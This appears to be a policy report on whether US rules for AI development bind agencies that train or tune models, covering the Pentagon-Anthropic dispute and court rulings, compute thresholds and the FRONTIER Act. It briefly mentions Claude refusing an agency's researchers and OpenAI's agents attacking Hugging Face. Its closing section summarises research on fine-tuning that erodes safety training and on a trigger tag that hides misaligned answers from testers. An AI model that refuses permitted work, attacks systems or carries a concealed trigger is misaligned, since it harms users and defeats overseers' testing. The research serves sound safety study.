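Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers can create an AI policy and find six months later that it is outdated. A rule about purposes might last longer. Tracking a protester is the same act whichever model an agency uses, while a fixed FLOP threshold becomes a worse measure of ability as developers get more from the same amount of computation. Horowitz, whose job in 2022 included updating Directive 3000.09, gave some direct evidence that drafters thought about this when he told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies. But he was describing one directive on weapons, and no comparable statement from the drafters of the 2024 framework has come to light.

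Purposes have become harder to separate, as Biden observed in NSM-25 when he wrote that a shared, multi-purpose AI capability might take over functions that agencies had handled with separate tools. If forty offices use one model, officials have to keep revising the list of purposes and may miss an important one. Development rules need not be rigid either. A duty to test every government-tuned model for its ability to write working malware contains no number that can go out of date, although the tests would need regular updating. Rounds was also talking about AI policy in general, including policy on use.

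### When the state trains the model

Some of these reasons become much weaker once an agency trains or fine-tunes a model itself. The division of labour no longer applies, because it depended on the developers being private companies. The agency also controls any changes it makes. Its own staff or contractors choose the data, run the training and hold the resulting weights, so it can inspect all three. If it fine-tunes a company's model, it may still know little about how the company trained the original.

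The competitive argument against a rule that binds only agencies is narrower. Such a rule would leave companies free to train models as they liked, but it could still delay the military's access to new tools, which the Trump administration clearly regards as a serious drawback.

Military responsibility can extend to training if a department names an officer who answers for each training run. Otherwise, the department may have nobody to hold responsible until the system goes into service. Civil liberties remain a good reason to restrict particular uses, and they also become a reason to control what goes into the training data. The case for flexible rules hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on who trained the model.

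The Pentagon already has frontier models tuned for government use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September 2026 that government-tuned models had recently come online on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for military staff. Whether that makes the Pentagon a developer or a customer with special requirements depends on who does the tuning.

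### "All lawful purposes" and the break with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best available test of these explanations. Anthropic worried about how its model would behave, and the Pentagon worried about what Anthropic had put into it. Either side could have made training the main issue, but they argued mostly about which uses should be permitted and who should decide.

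US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship in detail. Anthropic trained its models to follow human intentions more reliably. The commercial version of Claude also had safeguards that could detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, but the equivalent safeguards in Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

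Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

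Officials have also used the phrase "all lawful purposes" for the same standard. It makes the law the only limit on what the military may do with a product, so the supplier cannot add limits of its own. The standard's effect therefore depends heavily on who interprets the law and how they treat gaps in it. If Congress has never addressed a new way of analysing Americans' data, government lawyers may conclude that it is lawful, and the supplier has already agreed to allow it. The standard also covers only use, so a company could satisfy it without telling the Pentagon anything about how it trained or secured its model.

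### What each side argued

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. In an email on 15 January, he told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said he was not second-guessing how the military ran operations.

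The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military officers should decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Anthropic may have seen this as a concession because it allowed exceptions, but a commander could reasonably find it alarming during an operation.

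Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

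On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

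### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused a similar request on 8 April. Its judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of having courts manage wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

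| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Finding on motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Response to a refused contract term |

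By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had backed away from its central claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was in military systems. It had also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found had grown mainly out of the company's criticism of the government. She held that the designation violated the First Amendment and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

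The D.C. Circuit majority read the other law more broadly. The judges asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat a contractor as a risk for openly enforcing its contract.

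Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind the majority's finding. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Both look less serious in Lin's account. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin also describes an Anthropic executive questioning Claude's use in an operation. If that is the same episode, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

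The appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might fail in a crisis, and judges usually defer to the government on military risk. This helps explain the ruling, but the ruling is not strong evidence that the danger was real. The government's own conduct suggests otherwise. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities.

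### The latest position

The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the law that the D.C. Circuit considered. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

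On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials backed the request a week later. Their brief warned that developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

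On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request had appeared by early December.

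Michael's own position had not softened. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

### The part played by training and weight security

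Both sides made arguments about Claude's training, though neither proposed a rule about it. Anthropic defended its two prohibitions partly by citing how it had trained and tested Claude. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found no evidence for this in the government's record. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

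The government then made a different argument, that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral and policy views. This concern is about development, and Anthropic's lack of access after delivery is not enough to dismiss it, because tests might miss a tendency that the company had trained into the weights.

The argument seems to have influenced Washington. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority thought Claude's training methodology could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not alter the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) likewise says the court relied on Anthropic having trained the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. However, National Law Review's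 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) describes the risk as Anthropic's attempt to restrict deployment. The accounts are compatible if the restrictions gave the Pentagon its reason to distrust the training.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But both descriptions also apply to the models that replaced Claude. A company that agrees to "all lawful purposes" promises not to restrict its customer, but this doesn't make its model more predictable. The Pentagon responded to a concern about training by changing suppliers and contract terms, as a buyer would, rather than setting rules for training models.

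Weight security seems to have played no part. In the statement of facts, Lin mentions an 18-month vetting process that gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and approvals for handling sensitive government data in the cloud, but no argument about theft of Claude's weights. The parties may have raised the subject in other filings. But the dispute described in the order was about how much influence the supplier kept over the model, and the contract would not bind someone who stole the weights.

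## Civilian rules on development and compute, and how far they bind the state

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about contract terms, lawmakers elsewhere were writing rules that apply from the time a model is trained. The European Union and California have such laws in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, Illinois has passed one, and a bill is before Congress. Most of these measures use compute to decide which models they cover. As currently written, none of the American ones clearly binds a federal agency that trains its own model. A contractor training a model for the agency has more obligations, though some no longer apply once the work is classified.

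### Compute thresholds

Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required reports from "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" very capable models. Until the Commerce Department set a better test, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights passes 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when there is no model to test.

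The companies had to report their training plans, their measures to protect the weights, and the results of safety tests. Federal agencies did not have to report, because the requirement applied only to "companies". But the section had no exception for defence work, so a contractor training a model that large for the Pentagon would have had to report. A separate duty for owners of very large computing clusters also covered "other organizations or entities", which could arguably include a government laboratory. However, Biden was relying on the Defense Production Act, a law for dealing with industry, and Trump revoked the order before anyone tested the broader reading.

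California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a "person" who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows much the same pattern. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is trying to pass a federal equivalent. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes.

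All three states wrote their laws for private developers. Courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, and the US Constitution bars states from regulating federal agencies directly. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." Federal contractors have less protection. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law because it singled out people working for federal contractors at a nuclear site, but a law that treats all large developers alike does not have that defect.

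The Trump administration opposes state AI laws but has not displaced them. So far it has tried to do so through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The European exclusion

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body". A health ministry that trained a model above the threshold and put it on the market would therefore have the same duties as a company.

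Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whatever type of entity is involved, so it covers contractors as well as defence ministries. But a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, and a military system comes under it if the police later borrow it. Although the Act regulates models according to the compute used to train them, its military exclusion depends on a system's purpose.

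The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while the compute threshold applies to *models*, so on a literal reading a defence ministry's model might not be excluded until someone builds it into a system. The practical effect is probably small, because the duties on models mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the European market. A ministry that keeps its model to itself does not do that, and neither does an American agency that tunes a model in the United States for its own use.

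### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

Trump's main step on frontier development in 2026 was the 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It classifies models by capability rather than compute. The NSA and other agencies were to develop classified benchmarks of what models can do in cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for this assessment while a model is still "under development". They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

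The scheme comes close to a development rule for private models, but companies can decline to take part. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the section that sets up the scheme. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day window, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, and Trump delayed signing after industry objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

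The order does bind agencies, which had to set up the benchmarks and the voluntary framework within 60 days. It also directed the Pentagon to prioritize defending its information systems, but it does not require the Pentagon to submit its own models for assessment. The framework lets developers "provide the Federal Government with access", which makes little sense if the developer is the federal government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the order, likewise describes benchmarks against which "industry may assess their models". The order would not stop the NSA from testing a government-tuned model on the same benchmarks.

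The framework might deal with contractors more clearly, but the administration appears to have kept it confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged Trump to publish it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The accord's commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". The companies are to monitor their models during both training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. They are also to ensure that their models do not break into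 other systems.

The accord covers more of development than anything in NSPM-11, but it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Trump signed it, but its controls are for companies, and he did not promise that the Pentagon would adopt them for its own models.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (misprinted as "10✖26" in the introduced text). It defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model or started to.

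It is unclear whether the Pentagon is such an entity. It buys goods across state lines, and "entity" is broader than "person", but the bill never mentions agencies as developers, and courts would hesitate to infer that Congress meant one department to fine another. The model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which may not describe a model that runs only on a classified military network.

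Even if an agency did qualify, most of the duties would not apply to it. Safety frameworks, annual audits and registration apply only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body applies only to those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of $10 billion. The Pentagon could reach the spending figures, but it is funded by appropriations and has little revenue in the ordinary sense. Its only duties would probably be to publish a report when it supplied a model to a third party and to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of a critical safety incident.

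The bill repeats California's exclusion of "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. This narrows what a private developer has to assess but does not exempt the developer from the whole bill. Two kinds of critical incident, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, do not depend on that definition.

The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so some dangerous models could fall below it as training becomes more efficient. The June order's benchmarks do not have this weakness.

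The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of the bill's sponsors called for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The introduced version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revision that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

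Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The changes include broader incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns models that agencies train for their own use. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled House and Senate.

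| Rule | Trigger | Who it binds | Development by the state | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Companies, including contractors | Agencies outside the model duty; government clusters doubtful | None since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest model duties | Public or private providers on the EU market | Outside if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | Binding law |
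| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Private developers, including contractors | Federal agencies outside | Binding state law |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Development of frontier models | Private developers | Federal agencies outside | State laws; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Classified cyber benchmarks | Agencies that run the scheme; companies may volunteer | No duty to submit government models | Binding on agencies only |
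| White House accord | Training and deploying frontier models | Six companies, by their own promise | No commitment | None |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Entities in interstate or foreign commerce | Agencies doubtful; heavier duties very unlikely | Bill in committee |

### A company's base model and its Pentagon copy

Suppose a large California company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in the United States and Europe. The company then moves a copy into a classified facility, where its own cleared engineers fine-tune the model on intelligence reports and deliver the result to the Pentagon.

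California law applies in full while the company trains the base model. The company must follow its published framework, and it must publish a report when it releases the model. The EU's duties also apply, because the model is on the European market. The company may offer the model to the NSA for assessment. If it signed the accord, it has promised to monitor the training.

The company keeps its status under California law after the move into the classified facility, because it has still trained a frontier model. Any computation it uses for fine-tuning counts towards the total. The company has not released anything while its engineers work on the copy, but handing the copy to the Pentagon counts as deployment, because California treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use. If the fine-tuning amounts to a substantial modification, the company apparently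 must publish a new report.

The company can redact that report to protect national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A contract that forbids the company to reveal that the copy exists would presumably override the duty to publish. It is less clear whether a general secrecy clause would also excuse the company from applying its safety framework to the copy, since the company could do that without publishing anything. The Pentagon's contracts therefore give it considerable control over how much of the state's law applies to a model in the facility.

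The exclusion for lawful federal activity is also hard to apply. It clearly covers a lawful military cyberattack that uses the copy, but it probably does not cover the danger that a criminal steals the copy and uses it against a hospital. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because company engineers do work that a federal agency ordered. If that work counts as federal activity, the company might not need to assess the resulting risks.

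If someone stole the copy's weights, the company might not have to report the theft to California at first, because the state requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt. The bill includes no instructions for doing this when the copy's existence is classified, although it requires Commerce to restrict access to the reports.

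The EU's duties still apply to the base model but not to the copy, which never enters the European market. If the Pentagon later used the copy at a base in Germany for purely military work, Article 2(3) would exclude it.

If Pentagon staff did the fine-tuning instead, the company's duties would cover the base model and its delivery, but probably little of what happened afterwards. Changing the model would not place any duties on the Pentagon under state law, the June order or the accord.

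The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions, so suspending the base model could also cover the Pentagon's copy. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates, and any other "person" who knowingly acts with them, a term that may again exclude the Pentagon. The developer could therefore have to stop working on the copy while military staff continued to run it.

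The same section would also make orders by the Commerce Secretary the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, this could stop a Pentagon contracting officer from halting a Pentagon contractor's training run because of such a risk. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, since its apparent purpose is to protect companies from improvised government bans, but an exception for contracts would remove the doubt.

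### Should the state be exempt?

One argument for exemption is secrecy. A public report on a military model could reveal to an enemy what the model can do and what data went into it. An outside auditor would need a security clearance, and an incident report to a civilian office would create another copy of the secret that could be stolen. These are good reasons to limit who sees a report, but someone still needs to write it. The FRONTIER Act already addresses part of the problem by letting a company delay publishing its report on a confidential national security deployment if it sends the report to the Commerce Department first.

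Another argument is that defence belongs to the national government, and that it would be strange for California, or even the Commerce Secretary, to switch off a system that commanders were relying on in a war. This is a strong argument against outside control, but it does not apply to a rule that the president or the Defense Secretary sets and enforces through the chain of command.

Defenders of exemption can also point to separate oversight. Congress's armed services and intelligence committees can see classified programmes, inspectors general can investigate, and the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons before development. But an inspector general mostly checks whether officials followed the rules. If no rule requires an agency to test a model after fine-tuning it, an official who skips the test has not broken any rule.

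Each of these arguments depends on the state having adequate rules of its own. The EU Act's preamble suggests as much, since it justifies the national security exclusion partly by citing "specific national rules applicable to those activities". An exemption from civilian law is reasonable when an equivalent internal rule exists, but without one, similar training goes unregulated simply because the state is doing it.

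American environmental law handles exemptions for the government more carefully. Federal sites must follow hazardous waste rules, but the president can exempt one for up to a year at a time if the country's paramount interest requires it. In 1995, President Clinton used this power to protect classified information about the Air Force's site at Groom Lake, Nevada. The general rule still applied to the military, and the president had to take responsibility for the exemption and renew it each year to keep it in force.

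The assurance pillar of NSPM-11, summarised in FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*, is the beginning of an internal rule on development, since training affects how reliable and controllable a system is. But the pillar does not say when during development an agency must check reliability and controllability, or who outside the programme must see the results. The policy that was due in September could fill the gap by requiring agencies to test every government-tuned model on the NSA's cyber benchmarks before use. Secrecy would be a weak objection, because those benchmarks are already classified. A better objection is that the tests would not always be independent, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and would sometimes be testing its own department's work.

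## Training and adapting models inside government

Whether the government needs an internal rule on AI development depends partly on how much development it does itself. Officials and reporters describe military AI as customised, tailored or tuned, which can mean anything from giving a model new instructions to changing its weights. A rule on training matters mainly to agencies that change weights.

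### Four degrees of involvement

An agency can buy a model and run it unchanged, with the same weights the company uses to serve commercial customers. The agency may still insist on running the model on its own machines or on a network cut off from the internet.

An agency can also change what surrounds the model. A chat model normally receives hidden instructions before the user's first message, and many companies run separate filters that check requests and answers. The agency can have the instructions rewritten or the filters loosened. Claude Gov's safeguards, for example, recorded risk scores without blocking anything. The weights stay the same, so a technician can reverse the change quickly.

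Tuning a model goes further than changing its instructions because it produces new weights. To undo it reliably, the agency has to restore the old weights. Its effects are also harder to see, since nobody can read a changed weight the way they can read a changed instruction.

Finally, an agency or its contractor can train a new model, starting from random weights. Whoever trains it chooses all the data, and no company has tested an earlier version, so the agency is responsible for everything the model learns.

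| Involvement | What changes | What is publicly known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a model unchanged | Nothing in the model, though it may run on separate machines | Agencies do this on classified and unclassified networks |
| Changing instructions and safeguards | The text and filters around the model | Agencies do this, probably including on GenAI.mil |
| Tuning the weights | Some or all of the weights | The Army has tuned open models; the Pentagon has discussed tuning frontier models on classified data |
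| Training from the start | Everything | No agency is known to have trained a frontier-scale language model; the Pentagon has requested money for suitable hardware |

### Hosting a model and letting it read secrets

Much of the news about AI on secret networks concerns hosting. In 2024, for example, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet for American intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2024). Moving the model there involved no further training. In February 2026, Reuters reported that many companies were building custom tools for the military, but that most of the tools ran only on unclassified networks. Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models were available in classified settings, through third parties. Emil Michael told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system, had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok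 by September.

A hosted model can still work with classified documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the agency's files and adds them to the question, and the model answers from the combined text. The passages affect that answer but don't change the model's weights. In April, Fortune (2026) described a small group of firms that build this kind of software around commercial models so that organisations can use them without exposing their secrets. It also noted that documents given to an ordinary commercial service might end up in later training data or temporary storage.

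Retrieval is much easier to regulate than tuning because the agency can decide which files each user may search, and can remove a report from future answers by deleting it from the collection. Neither control works as well once the agency has tuned a model on the report.

### The "military-tuned" models on GenAI.mil

On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the number of potential users at three million in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Two weeks later, Vincent described frontier models on the platform as "military-tuned" and "government-tuned", terms that sound as if someone had retrained the models.

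The public descriptions of the products neither support that reading nor rule it out. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's announcement described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" and centred on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions, files and tools that a user attaches to an existing model, so it needs no training. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* also describes ChatGPT Mil as a day-to-day assistant.

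Both models on the platform are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. A model trained on secret reports would presumably have to stay on a secret network, so "tuned" almost certainly does not mean trained on classified intelligence here. OpenAI or xAI may have adjusted the weights using unclassified material, or may have changed only the instructions, filters and hosting.

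The Pentagon examined ChatGPT before approving it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports months of security testing. Such tests can establish whether the service protects military data, but not necessarily how a model behaves after it is changed.

A less prominent project offers better evidence that the government tunes weights. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024), Daniel Ruiz and John Sell describe three generations of TRACLM, a family of open models that an Army research centre fine-tuned to handle the service's vocabulary and tasks. The centre also built a set of tests, MilBench, to measure models' knowledge of the Army. TRACLM was far less capable than frontier models, but it shows that a military office with modest resources can act as a developer. It also shows that such an office naturally tests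 whether tuning improved the model's performance at the job.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an American defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, gives surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as examples of material that could become embedded in the models.

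The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in accredited data centres, using a copy of a company's model. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would run trials with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had covered training for older computer vision models, but this was the first known sign that makers of language models might train on classified data.

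Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of. Retrieval can supply a report about one event, but a model trained on thousands of reports might also pick up patterns that no single report contains. Nobody outside government can say how large this benefit would be, and the proposed trials are a sensible way to find out.

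The plan was still under discussion in March, and no public report has since confirmed that training on classified data has begun. The Pentagon would still own the data, but that alone would not make it the owner of the tuned weights, so a contract would have to settle who owns the weights and who can delete them.

People who build AI for secret networks may also overestimate how much control curated data gives them. An undated article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, argues that users should trust the process rather than the AI, because an isolated network prevents leaks and "the curated data means it only knows what we want it to know". That could be true of a model trained entirely on curated data. But a tuned commercial model still has most of what it learned from its developer's training data, which includes trillions of tokens that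 the agency did not choose.

### How tuning can change behaviour outside the task

Fine-tuning alters weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If engineers tune Sextant on intelligence reports, the training program corrects its predictions about those reports but does not check whether Sextant still refuses to help with a nerve agent. The refusal will survive only if the corrections happen to leave it intact or the engineers take steps to preserve it.

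Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They took chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests and, without trying to make them less safe, tuned them on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Then they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies. The share of replies with the worst score rose from about 5% to a little over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for a small version of Llama 2.

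Those models are now old, and the size of the effect depended on the data and training settings. Adding examples of safe refusals to the training data reduced the damage without eliminating it. An agency could use the same remedy, but it would first have to measure the problem.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising the enslavement of humans by AI or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

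In two comparisons, the researchers found that the effect did not appear when they tuned on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the context seems to have mattered. In another version, the researchers used flawed code only when the user's message contained a particular tag, and secure code otherwise. This model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present and almost never without it, so someone who tested it without knowing the tag would have concluded that it was safe.

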